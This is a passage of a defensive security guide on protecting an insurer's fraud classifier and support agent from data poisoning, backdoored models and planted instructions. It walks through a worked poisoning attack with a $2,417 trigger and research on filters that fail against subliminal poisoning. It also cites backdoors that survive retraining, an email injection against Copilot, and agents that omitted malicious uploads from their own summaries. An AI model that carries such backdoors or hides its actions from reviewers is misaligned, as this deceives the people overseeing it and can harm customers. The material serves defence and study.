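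False alarms also add up across layers. An attack succeeds only if every layer misses it, but any one layer can stop an honest customer. If three independent layers each flag 2% of honest claims, together they flag about 5.9%. Out of 10,000 honest claims a month, that is roughly 590 delayed customers, compared with 200 for a single layer. The real figure can be higher than an estimate based on testing each layer separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from individual safeguards that their full set would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83% when they tested it.

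The money for another layer might do more good elsewhere. Adding an independent layer that catches half of what the existing ones miss halves the joint miss rate. Improving an existing layer so that it misses 5% of attacks instead of 10% has the same effect, provided that the layers stay independent. If the improvement costs less and causes fewer false alarms, the insurer should choose it. The insurer should also compare both options with protecting the labelling firm's route.

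False confidence is probably the most serious objection to layered defence. A manager who sees three 10% miss rates may multiply them and conclude that almost nothing gets through. Staff may also check less carefully because they expect the next layer to catch their mistakes, so adding a layer can weaken the existing ones. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, estimates from individual safeguards overstated the safety of the full set whenever the comparison was precise enough to tell.

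These objections are good reasons not to judge security by the number of layers, but they do not show that one control is better. Correlation reduces the benefit of a second layer without eliminating it. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, adding a layer reduces successful attacks whenever it blocks any that the others let through. The insurer has to find out how many of these it blocks and whether that justifies the false alarms and the expense.

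### Testing whether one weakness defeats several layers

A penetration test can provide some of this information, but one that ends at the outermost layer doesn't test the layers behind it. If the testers cannot write to the training folder, the insurer still doesn't know whether its data checks would have rejected their records. To find out, the insurer can switch off one layer at a time on a copy of the system and let the testers repeat the attack. If switching off the folder's permissions alone lets false records reach the classifier, the insurer had only one working layer on that route.

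The testers should also start from a single weakness and find out how many layers it defeats. For example, they could be given the training pipeline's credential and check whether it lets them write to the training folder, switch off the alert for new files, replace the live classifier and delete the stored copies. If it allows all four, the insurer's controls for prevention, detection and recovery amount to one layer against anyone who steals that credential. The insurer can fix this by protecting the alerts and the stored copies with separate credentials that the pipeline cannot use.

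Testers can plant harmless faulty records to measure how often two data checks fail together. Suppose they plant 200, and each check misses 20. If the misses are independent, about 2 records should get past both checks. If 9 do, the checks fail together 4.5 times as often as independence predicts. Ghanem proposes a similar ratio for a model that writes software and the model that checks it, and recommends measuring the ratio again after every model update. A low ratio on planted records would not show that the checks fail independently on attacks the testers did not think of.

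The testers also need to attack the assembled system. If a separate attack defeats each layer, the testers have shown that every layer can fail, but there may be no single attack that gets past them all. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore distinguish three questions: whether an attacker can defeat each layer separately, whether the layers fail on the same input, and whether an attack on the whole system succeeds. The insurer mainly needs the third answer, for each route an attacker could take.

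Some common causes will not show up in such a test. The filters that the insurer buys from two suppliers may be built on the same open-weight model, and nothing in its own network may reveal this. The insurer has to ask both suppliers which models they use.

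## Controls against poisoning, from data collection to recovery

The insurer can act against poisoning before data reaches its training folder, and even after a poisoned model has paid out money. Most of these controls are described in NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) and OWASP's online guide, which now also covers AI agents. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encouraged federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review the NSA guidance.

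### Where the data came from

Source vetting means finding out who made a dataset or model, and how, before using it. The NSA says companies should strongly consider requiring suppliers to certify formally that their products are free of known compromised data. This helps against careless suppliers, but a supplier that hasn't noticed a poisoning can sign in good faith, and a malicious one can lie. The insurer learns more if the supplier also shows test results for its data filters.

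Text collected from the open web has no supplier who could certify it. The NSA suggests trusting an item, such as a picture with its caption, only if it appears on many different websites, because an attacker would then have to poison many of them. The guidance also says that a company should not use such data if it cannot check it properly. The insurer can follow this advice for its classifier but probably not for its support agent, since the publisher of the open-weight model has already collected the training data.

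Provenance is a verifiable record of where data came from and who changed it. For a settled claim, it would name the customer, the garage and the adjuster who assigned the label, and list every later edit. The NSA recommends keeping this record in a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite, so that nobody can alter the history unnoticed.

A complete history does not make a claim true. The fraud ring that files genuine claims through one garage has perfect provenance, because the record correctly identifies the customers, the garage and the adjuster. The insurer still needs the record to enforce a limit on claims per garage, and to find all of a garage's claims if that garage later turns out to be crooked.

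### Who can change the data

Restricting write access stops attackers from editing stored data directly. OWASP recommends separate areas for collecting data, preparing it and training on it, each open only to the people who work there. Checks in the training area can catch tampering from any earlier stage, but an attacker who can write to that area after the checks have run avoids them all, so it needs the most protection.

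Logging helps the insurer notice when people misuse the access they still have. The log should record who made each change and when, and unusual changes, such as edits in the middle of the night, should raise an alert. The NSA also wants whoever revises a dataset to sign the revision. When a training job opens the database, it should check the database's certificate and stop if the check fails.

These controls depend on authorised people being honest and on nobody else using their accounts. If a bribed contractor relabels claims, the changes look like ordinary work in the log. A thief with an engineer's password and signing key can produce correctly signed changes. The insurer can reduce this risk by requiring a second person to approve any bulk change to labels. None of these measures affects the public claims form.

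### Hashes, signatures, file formats and inventories

The insurer can record the hash of each dataset and model file when it approves them, then calculate the hash again just before using the file. If somebody has swapped the classifier in the registry, the two hashes will differ. An attacker who can also replace the recorded hash will get past this check, so the insurer should store the hashes where the pipeline's credentials cannot change them. The check also cannot detect tampering that happened before the insurer recorded the hash.

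A digital signature also proves who released a model, as long as nobody has stolen the publisher's secret key. **It does not prove that the model is clean.** A publisher who unknowingly trained on poisoned text will sign a backdoored model, and the signature will be valid.

The signature should cover the model's weights, its configuration files, the code that runs it and its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. OWASP points out that a change to any of the components beyond the weights can also alter the model's behaviour.

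Model files in formats such as Python's pickle can contain malicious code. Pickle stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it, and an attacker can add instructions that start another program. A format that holds only numbers and their labels avoids this problem. To find malicious code in models from less trusted sources, OWASP also suggests listing the layers without loading the model, looking for unfamiliar components, and then running the model on an isolated machine while watching its network traffic. These checks are not designed to detect harmful weights.

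A component inventory, or AI bill of materials, lists the models, datasets, software and outside services that make up a system, with their versions and hashes. If a supplier announces that one of its datasets was poisoned, the insurer can look up which of its own models used that dataset. The inventory may be incomplete, because a supplier may leave out a dataset or not know about it. OWASP warns that an inventory blocks nothing until somebody builds a check that uses it. For example, the insurer's deployment software could refuse any model whose hash is missing from the inventory.

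### Filtering the training data

Data filters look for poisoned records before training. They rely on an argument that Cinà and colleagues set out in their 2022 survey, that a poisoned record must differ from the others somehow or it would not affect the model. Some filters therefore remove outliers, which are records whose contents, or the activations they produce, are far from the rest. Another method trains the model with and without a record and rejects the record if it lowers accuracy. This works against poisoning that damages the model generally, but it can miss a good backdoor, which doesn't lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

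By 2022, researchers had proposed many defences against poisoning but had rarely tried hard to break them. Cinà and colleagues categorised more than 70 defences but listed only four adaptive attacks, which together broke about eight defences. They listed only successful attacks, so other defences may have survived tests that the list leaves out. Still, they called for much more adaptive testing, and found that only about a sixth of the defences had been tested against more than one kind of trigger. Most of this work concerned images.

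Recent filters for language models can do very well against known attacks. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, calculate how training on a single example would change the weights of the model's output layer. They split this change into its 16 strongest directions and measure how evenly it is spread among them. If *p*ⱼ is the share belonging to direction *j*, the score is

−Σ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ ÷ ln 16.

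The score is 0 if one direction accounts for the whole change and 1 if all 16 contribute equally. Ordinary examples mostly reinforce what the model has already learned, so their scores tend to be low. A poisoned example must also train the model to link the trigger to the planted response, which spreads the change over more directions.

Zhao and colleagues tested the filter with four types of attack on each of four question-answering datasets. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 50% to 99.5% of triggered questions. The filter caught every poisoned example, and the success rate fell to zero in all 16 cases. The filter takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so the insurer could check 100,000 customer conversations in about 30 to 90 minutes. Its drawback is false alarms, which made up 42% to 47% of the flagged examples on one dataset, judging by the reported scores.

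All the attacks in these tests taught the model to add the same malicious link to its answers. Filters do much worse when the poisoned examples look like normal work. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters on poisoned examples that were relevant to the subject and contained nothing harmful. Most versions of the filters found none of these examples, and the best missed more than half.

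In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) present the most serious challenge to filtering. They told one language model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to general questions. They then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the subject. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching brevity, with "59°" as the answer to a question about temperature, for example. Other models trained on them still came to favour the United Kingdom.

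Draganov and colleagues tested 11 data-level defences, and none reliably stopped the attack. In one test, they gave the filtering model an exact description of the attack and its target. In another, a different model rewrote every answer. They also made a version of the attack in which the preference appeared only after a password.

In the main experiments, though, the attacker supplied the entire dataset, and the effect weakened as the poisoned share fell. The planted behaviour was a preference, which is very different from making an agent pay the wrong person. The result matters most to the insurer if it buys a complete set of synthetic conversations to fine-tune its agent. In that case, it should not count on a filter to make an untrustworthy supplier's data safe.

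Filtering is still worthwhile because it takes few resources and many attackers will reuse a known method. OWASP suggests two thresholds, one for removing extreme records automatically and a lower one for sending records to a person for review. The insurer can test the filter by planting poisoned records and counting how many it catches. Some of these should resemble ordinary claims, since the fraud ring would file claims like that.

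### Making training less sensitive

Both sets of guidance suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. In language models, extra clean data made little difference in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, but it would help against Draganov and colleagues' attack, which depended on the share of data that was poisoned. The insurer cannot know in advance which kind of attack it faces.

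The insurer can also train several classifiers on different parts of the data and let them vote, so that an attacker has to corrupt most of them. The protection depends on how the insurer divides the data. Suppose the ring has 60 poisoned claims among 300,000, and the insurer splits the data randomly among five classifiers. Each gets about 12 poisoned claims out of 60,000, the same share as before. If the insurer instead puts all claims from any one garage into the same part, a ring with one garage can corrupt only one vote in five. Splitting the data also leaves each classifier with less to learn from, so all five may be less accurate.

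### Controls that work even if the model is poisoned

A poisoned model can do only the harm that the rest of the system allows. Least privilege limits that harm by giving each person or program only the access its task requires. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the basic components of an agent, along with sandboxes (isolated environments for running tools) and narrowly limited credentials.

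For the insurer's agent, this means the lookup tool should return only the logged-in customer's file. The tool has to take the customer's identity from the login system, because a backdoored agent can name someone else if it supplies the identity itself. Likewise, the refund tool should not let the agent choose the destination account.

The control fails when the attacker needs only permitted actions. If an agent may change a customer's address and send cheques, an attacker can use it to steal money, even though each permission looks reasonable on its own. The insurer should therefore examine combinations of tools, and could block payments for some days after a change of address.

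These limits can't depend on a careful user. Qi and colleagues describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to company documents and email, where a specially written email could lead the assistant to expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has patched the flaw.

The fraud classifier has no tools, but the insurer can limit how much depends on its score. It might require an adjuster to inspect the evidence for every claim above $2,500, whatever the score. Attackers who learn of this threshold will stay below it, so the insurer should also inspect a random sample of the smaller claims that the classifier passes. If it inspects 5% and a ring files 50 staged claims, the chance that it inspects at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. With a 2% sample, the chance is about 64%.

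Random inspection also lets the insurer check the classifier against labels that do not depend on it.

The insurer can require a person's approval for irreversible actions, such as sending money abroad or deleting a file. The approver needs to see the actual payment and the documents behind it. SilentCall's agents never mentioned their malicious uploads, so an agent's own summary could omit the action the approver should stop. The approval rule should depend on the action, not on how confident the model seems, since a backdoored model may seem confident even when its action is malicious.

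A reviewer who gets 300 approval requests a day and has never found a bad one will probably start approving them without checking. The insurer can reduce the number of requests by making more actions reversible. For example, if it holds payments to new bank accounts for three days, staff can cancel a bad one during that time, and fewer payments need approval in advance.

Runtime monitoring means checking for problems while the system is running. A monitor can check each tool call before it runs. In SilentCall, such a monitor caught every malicious call, but it had only one malicious command to recognise. The insurer can also track results over time, such as the amount paid to each garage. The NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual changes in a system's performance suggest natural drift, while abrupt ones suggest an attack. This rule could mislead the insurer, because a patient fraud ring also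 produces gradual changes.

### One attack, from a false record to a wrong payment

OWASP mentions a fraud model that attackers have trained to ignore transactions of one amount. A criminal group could do this to the insurer's classifier. The group would steal a data engineer's password, open the training folder, and find 80 settled claims that adjusters had marked as fraudulent. It would then change the repair bill in each to $2,417 and relabel the claims as honest. In the earlier example, the classifier failed at about 60 poisoned claims, so 80 should be enough.

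| What happens | Which control could act | If that control fails |
|---|---|---|
| The group logs in as the engineer | A second login step, such as a hardware key | The group can edit the training data |
| It changes 80 old claims | Second-person approval of bulk relabelling | The log shows routine work by the engineer |
| The insurer prepares the data | Comparison with the payment system, which has the original bills | The false records enter training |
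| The insurer trains and tests a new classifier | Validation on claims with checked labels | The classifier probably passes, as few test claims are for $2,417 |
| The insurer signs and deploys it | None, since the hash and signature are correct | The poisoned classifier goes live |
| The group files staged claims for $2,417 | Random inspection of passed claims | An adjuster approves them on the score |
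| The insurer pays | A hold on new accounts, and an alert for repeated amounts | The money is gone, and the insurer has to recover |

Comparing the data with the payment system is probably the best control here, because it only requires checking whether two records of the same bill match, without having to recognise poison. To defeat it, the group would also need to change the payment system, which the engineer's password should not give them access to. The comparison would not help if the group had filed real claims for $2,417 through the public form, because both records would then match.

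The later controls determine the size of the loss. If the insurer inspects 5% of passed claims at random, the first of the group's claims it inspects will on average be the 20th, after about $48,000 in staged claims. An alert for five claims with the same amount in a month would stop the attack at about $12,000. A group that expected such an alert could choose a less obvious trigger, such as any bill ending in 17 cents, and the insurer would then have to rely on the inspections.

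### Recovery

Suppose an inspector finds that the 20th car was never damaged. The classifier may have missed this fraud by chance. To check, the inspector can change one detail of the claim at a time and score it again. If the score jumps when the bill changes from $2,417 to $2,600, the original amount is suspicious, and the insurer should look for other claims for $2,417.

The insurer should now stop relying on the classifier and close the route used in the attack, or the attackers could poison its replacement. It also needs to keep a copy of the poisoned model and the logs. If staff delete them in a hurry, the insurer loses the best evidence of what the trigger was and when the attack began.

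To find out when the attack happened, the insurer needs clean snapshots, which are copies of the training data taken at fixed points in time and stored where neither the engineers nor the pipeline can change them. Settled claims should rarely change, so if the April and May snapshots differ in 80 of them, the insurer has found both the false records and the month of the attack. It can then restore the original records. If it kept only the current data, it would have to search all 300,000 claims without knowing what to look for.

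Next, the insurer has to find every model that used the bad data. This is easy if it recorded the hash of the training set for each version. The May, June and July versions of the classifier are affected. So are any other models trained on the same folder, perhaps one that sets prices, and any models that learned from the classifier's scores. Without such records, the insurer has to suspect every model that might have used the folder.

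The insurer can then check the April classifier's hash and roll back to it. This takes minutes, but an old classifier may miss new kinds of fraud, so the insurer may want to send more claims to investigators for a while. Rolling back fails if the tampering began before the oldest snapshot. A patient attacker can wait until the clean snapshots have been deleted, and the insurer cannot keep every snapshot because it may have to delete old customer records at some point.

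Retraining on the restored data produces an up-to-date replacement. Before retraining, the insurer should correct the 80 records and also re-examine or leave out the claims that the poisoned versions passed. These include the group's 19 earlier staged claims, which adjusters recorded as honest after the poisoned classifier passed them. If they stay in the training set with that label, the new classifier will learn the same false association. The insurer now knows the trigger, so it can also test the new classifier on fraudulent claims for $2,417.

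The support agent is harder to replace because the insurer didn't train the underlying model. If the poison was in the insurer's own conversations, the insurer can fine-tune the original downloaded model again on clean conversations. If the backdoor came with the download, the insurer can switch to a different base model and repeat the fine-tuning, or try to remove the backdoor from the model it has.

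### Removing a backdoor by further training

According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) showed that some backdoors can survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, could even teach the model to recognise its trigger better without removing the planted behaviour.

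Researchers have since tried less direct methods, such as planting a second backdoor with a known trigger and training it away in the hope that the attacker's backdoor disappears with it. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) proposes a defence of this kind that doesn't require knowing the attacker's trigger or its effect.

Huang and colleagues tested the procedure in August 2026 on a tool-using agent with 8 billion parameters. The original backdoors made the agent do something harmful, such as delete a file or transfer money, in response to a location, a range of network addresses, a language or a formal style of writing. In 115 experiments, planting a second backdoor was enough to erase the first in about 56% of cases. In the others, the original survived at least partly, or its trigger now set off the second backdoor's action.

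Training away the second backdoor then removed almost all the original backdoors that remained. The original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs with detailed results. Teaching the agent simply to carry on with the user's task worked in 21 of 22 runs, compared with 14 of 18 for teaching it to announce the trigger and refuse.

An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When an agent had two to four, the first step erased only about 36% of them. Even when the researchers knew one of the original triggers and trained that backdoor away, the others still succeeded at least 5% of the time in 8 of 60 measurements. The researchers also found traces of trigger recognition inside a treated agent that no longer misbehaved.

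These results are more encouraging than those in *Sleeper Agents*, but they come from one model and one set of tasks, and the researchers had not designed the backdoors to resist removal. Other researchers have built backdoors to survive continued fine-tuning, and an adaptive attacker would probably use one.

The insurer would also have trouble telling whether the treatment had worked. Huang and colleagues could measure success because they knew the original triggers. The insurer can confirm only that the backdoor it planted itself is gone, and the attacker's may remain. If it has good evidence that the downloaded model is poisoned, it should replace the model when it can. Further training makes more sense for a model that it merely distrusts, or for one it must keep using, with the agent's refund tool switched off, until a replacement is ready.

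## How testing and controls fit into a company's security strategy

The insurer cannot afford every control and test at once, so it has to decide what to protect first and against whom. It could start with *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European standards body ETSI, also known as EN 304 223. Companies that follow it must keep an inventory of their AI assets and how they depend on one another, and analyse the threats to them.

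### Deciding what to protect first

For each model, the insurer lists the data sources, the people who can change them, any downloaded base model, and what happens as a result of its output. Listing the data sources matters because several models may use the same folder. If the insurer also trains a pricing model on the settled claims, a fraud ring that poisons those claims to mislead the fraud classifier may distort prices as well.

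The next step is threat modelling, which means working out who might attack each item on the list, how they would reach it and what they would gain. ETSI says this should cover data poisoning and attacks that extract training data.

People may rule out threats too quickly at this stage. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked practitioners how relevant poisoning was to them. Those who dismissed it most often said that outsiders could not reach the training data (14 mentions). In another eight answers, practitioners doubted that any attacker would be motivated to try. The insurer should check such reasons before accepting them. Both are wrong for its classifier, since anyone can file a claim and a fraud ring has an obvious motive.

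The insurer then estimates the harm. Suppose its staff guess that a fraud ring has a 5% chance of poisoning the classifier this year and would steal $400,000. They also guess a 0.1% chance that a backdoored base model will leak customers' medical files, at a cost of $20 million. Both threats have an expected cost of $20,000 a year. But the insurer has long experience of fraud rings and almost none of backdoored models. If the chance of a leak is ten times higher or lower than the staff guessed, its expected cost is $200,000 or $2,000, so a ranking by expected cost would depend largely on a guess.

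A more useful question is how likely an attack must be for a control to be worth its price. Making the agent's lookup tool return only the logged-in customer's file might take $5,000 of engineers' time and prevent nearly all of the $20 million loss. The change would pay for itself within a year if the annual chance of the attack is above one in 4,000. It also stops ordinary customers from tricking the agent into revealing other people's files, so the insurer can justify it without deciding how dangerous model suppliers are. The insurer should also give extra weight to any loss big enough to close the company.

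### Two models, two plans

One penetration test can cover the weaknesses that the two models share, such as those in the pipeline's credentials and the model registry. Otherwise, the models face different attackers and need different tests.

| | Fraud classifier | Support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers to expect | Fraud rings and dishonest labellers | Customers and garages who plant instructions, and possibly a malicious model publisher |
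| What they can reach | Claims and labels | The chat, uploaded documents, and the base model before the download |
| Worst likely harm | Months of payments on staged claims | Leaked medical files and refunds to the wrong people |
| Most useful tests | Poisoning a copy of the pipeline, and attacking from a labeller's account | Planting instructions in documents, and replacing the model with a deliberately hostile one |
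| Check on each new version | Claims with trusted labels | A fixed set of attacks on the tools, each repeated many times |
| Outsiders to question | The labelling firm | The publisher of the base model |

An insurer that can buy 30 days of testing a year might spend 10 on the shared systems, 5 on the classifier and 15 on the agent. The classifier gets fewer days because the insurer's own data scientists can do the most important work on it, which is measuring how many poisoned claims it can withstand. The agent gets the most because it reads text from strangers all day, and experienced testers are better than data scientists at inventing ways to exploit that.

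The split depends on what the agent can do. If it only answered questions from public documents, a successful attack would do little damage, and the insurer could move most of those 15 days to the classifier or the shared systems.

The insurer should spend few of the agent's days looking for a backdoor planted by a state group, and should instead use the hostile replacement model to cover that attacker.

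### Rules of engagement for a machine-learning test

The rules of engagement for such a test should name the exact model versions, since an attack that fails on the May classifier might work on the June one. They should also state how many times the testers will repeat each attack on the agent. An ordinary penetration test may not need these details.

If the testers use the live agent, the rules must limit what they may make it do. For example, the rules might allow refunds of up to $1, and only to accounts the insurer created for the test. If the agent reveals a real customer's file, the testers should stop, record only enough to prove the problem, and delete the rest. If a supplier hosts a model or a server, the insurer also needs the supplier's permission to test it.

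Some tests create dangerous files, such as a copy of the classifier with a planted backdoor. The copy looks like any other version, so an engineer could put it into service by mistake. The testers should keep such copies outside the model registry and record their hashes so that the deployment software can block them. Somebody should then be responsible for deleting them.

ETSI recommends independent security testers with technical skills relevant to the AI system. The insurer could use one team to test the network and the agent's tools, and another with experience of poisoning attacks.

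### What should prompt a retest

The insurer retrains its classifier every month. It can't order a penetration test each time, and it doesn't need one after routine retraining, which doesn't change the permissions or data sources. Other changes, such as adding a data source, can immediately invalidate an earlier test result.

| Change | What the earlier test no longer covers | What to do |
|---|---|---|
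| Monthly retraining on the same sources | The behaviour of the new classifier | Validate it on claims with trusted labels |
| A new data source, such as photographs from garages | Who can influence training | Test write access and data checks on the new route, then poison a copy again |
| A new labelling firm | Who can change labels, and how many | Repeat the attack from a labeller's account |
| A new base model for the agent | How easily planted instructions manipulate it | Repeat all the attacks on the agent, and question the new publisher |
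| A new tool permission, such as changing bank details | How much harm a manipulated agent can do | Test the new tool alone and with each existing one |

The agent has four tools, which make six possible pairs. A fifth tool adds four more pairs to test.

ETSI says developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again, but does not define "major". The insurer should therefore list in advance which updates count as major, since a team with a deadline will be tempted to call its change minor. A new tool permission may be easy to miss because it can be a single line in a settings file, with no new model or software version. ETSI is stricter about threat modelling, which companies must revisit whenever they add or update a setting.

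If the insurer rents a model instead of downloading one, the supplier may replace it without the insurer noticing. ETSI suggests developers offer previews and numbered versions so customers can test a new model before switching to it.

Between tests, the insurer's software can compare file hashes whenever it loads a model, check each tool call before it runs, and watch for permission changes and unusual payments to a garage. Companies that follow the ETSI standard must log what the system and its users do, but the standard only recommends analysing the logs, so a company could meet the mandatory part without anyone reading them. The insurer should make a named person responsible for each alert and trigger the alerts deliberately once a month to check that this person responds.

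### Questions for a supplier whose training nobody can inspect

Companies have often assumed that their suppliers handle security. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, by Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) at Microsoft, found that many security analysts expected popular machine-learning software to be already secured against attacks on models. Ten of the 28 organisations interviewed rented machine learning as a service, and one respondent said they expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

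The insurer can't inspect how the publisher trained the agent's base model, but it can ask:

- Where did the training data come from, and can you find out whether a particular web page was in it?
- Which other models did you build on?
- Who could change the data or the weights, and how would you notice?
- How did you test for backdoors, and how many did your testers find when you planted some yourself?
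- If you discover poisoning later, how soon will you tell us?
- Can we keep using the exact version that we tested?

ETSI warns that people will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Developers who follow its standard must therefore document where their public training data came from, and should record at least the source and when they obtained it. If someone later reports a poisoned web page, the developer can check the records for it.

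The insurer can check some of the answers, for example by naming 20 web pages and asking which of them were in the training data on a given date. If the publisher takes a month to reply rather than a day, it probably doesn't have usable records. As with formal certificates, a malicious publisher can still lie about everything else.

The publisher of a free open-weight model may not reply, since it has no contract with the insurer. ETSI accepts that some of its provisions for developers apply less well to open-source models. But a company that deploys a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls to reduce it. It must also rerun evaluations on any released model it intends to use. If the insurer gets no answers, it could let the agent look up policies but leave refunds to its staff.

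### What companies report

Kumar and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. They found that nearly nine in ten organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. They give the figure as 25 of 28 in their introduction but 22 of 25 in their results, where they exclude three government bodies that did not answer the question satisfactorily. Ten organisations named poisoning as the attack that would affect them most, more than named any other, but only six were ready to assign staff to deal with attacks on machine learning. The interviews predate today's language models, so they are weak evidence of how well prepared companies are now.

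In a survey of 139 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, 24 (17.3%) said that somebody or something had circumvented their AI systems. When asked for details, only five described an attack on machine learning. Three described evasion, though two of them, who worked with autonomous vehicles, doubted that it was deliberate. The other two described poisoning. In one case, a partner company's employees, who had the same access as the insurer's contractor, stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data because they feared that automation would replace them.

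Other respondents described data breaches, stolen computing power or nothing specific. One reported seeing poisoning and evasion in a penetration test. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and online communities, so 17.3% is not an estimate for companies in general. The answers about concern also need caution, because some people rated an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model, as highly relevant. It still scored well below the real attacks.

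More recent figures come from Pentera, which sells security-testing software and surveyed 300 US security leaders for a 2026 report. According to the Greek trade publication Infocom, 75% protected their AI systems with older tools made for cloud services, applications and programming interfaces, while 11% used tools designed for AI. Half named a lack of in-house expertise as an obstacle, and only 17% named the budget. No respondent claimed a complete view of how their organisation used AI, so many of them could not have written the inventory that planning starts with. Pentera benefits if companies believe they have the money to test their systems but lack the tools and expertise. The reported figures don't show whether companies with AI-specific tools suffered fewer attacks.

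### What laws and standards require

The main rules treat a duty to have controls differently from a duty to test them. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or of pre-trained components, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The article does not mention penetration testing, but a company would find it hard to show that its measures work without testing them. A checklist in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* lists completed robustness test reports as evidence of compliance.

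Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. A system already in service on the relevant date will generally come under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

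Article 15 probably doesn't apply to either of the insurer's two models. *Annex III*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk uses, but not claims-fraud detection or customer support. If the insurer built fraud detection into a health-insurance pricing system, the whole system would still be high-risk, according to the law firm William Fry's reading of draft guidelines. The fraud detection would fall outside that category only if it were a separate system with its own purpose.

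EIOPA (2025), the EU's insurance supervisor, issued an opinion on lower-risk AI that it describes as clarifying existing principles. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) interprets the opinion to mean that EIOPA expects insurers to monitor their AI systems and make them resilient to data poisoning. The insurer therefore shouldn't delay this work because of the postponed dates.

DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act for the financial sector, includes a duty to test. According to A&O Shearman, significant institutions must undergo threat-led tests under the act. These tests are based on intelligence about likely attackers, so if it points to ransomware gangs, the testers may never test a model. The insurer should ask its supervisor whether the duty applies. If it does, the insurer could propose a scenario in which attackers target the claims data.

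In the US, NIST is drafting guidance called the Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Comments on the preliminary draft closed on 30 January 2026. The project page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, where SI stands for "super intelligence", and lists the work as still under review. NIST is also preparing overlays, which adapt its existing catalogue of security controls to AI systems. Neither project by itself requires private companies to do any testing.

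The ETSI standard is the most specific about testing. Developers must test the security of every model they release, and companies must test a system before putting it into service. The insurer adapts its models and also runs them, so both requirements would apply to it. But the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation linked to the standard. The requirements therefore bind a company that has adopted the standard or agreed by contract to follow it.

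| Rule | Duty to test | Duty to have controls |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No penetration test named | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| DORA | Threat-led tests for significant institutions | Yes, for digital security in general |
| NIST's profile and overlays | None | None, as they are guidance still in preparation |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Yes, for companies that adopt it | Yes, for companies that adopt it |

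### Whether basic security should come first

Many security specialists think companies should spend on ordinary security before they worry about models. One analyst told Kumar and colleagues that their main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". When Grosse and colleagues asked about the most pressing challenges in AI security, they counted 35 mentions of ordinary security problems and 21 of attacks on machine learning. Ordinary fixes also protect against more kinds of attack. If the insurer stops clerks from writing to the training folder, it blocks one route for poisoning and reduces the damage that a stolen password can do.

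This is a good argument for fixing the insurer's known holes in that order, but a weaker one for postponing all work on models, partly because the surveys include only attacks that somebody noticed. Basic security also wouldn't have stopped the employees who sabotaged the labels, since labelling was their job, and it wouldn't stop the ring that files genuine claims through one garage.

The two kinds of work don't always compete for the same resources either. If Pentera's respondents are typical, expertise is scarcer than money. The engineer who locks down storage folders often isn't the one who would measure how many poisoned claims the classifier can withstand, so the insurer can do both in the same month.

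The insurer should decide what can wait by asking what it would lose by waiting. It can postpone scanning the downloaded model, because the weights will be the same next year and the scanners may be better. It has to test a new refund tool before customers can use it. It also has to start saving snapshots of the training data and records of who changed each label now, because they cost little and it may not be able to recreate them later.
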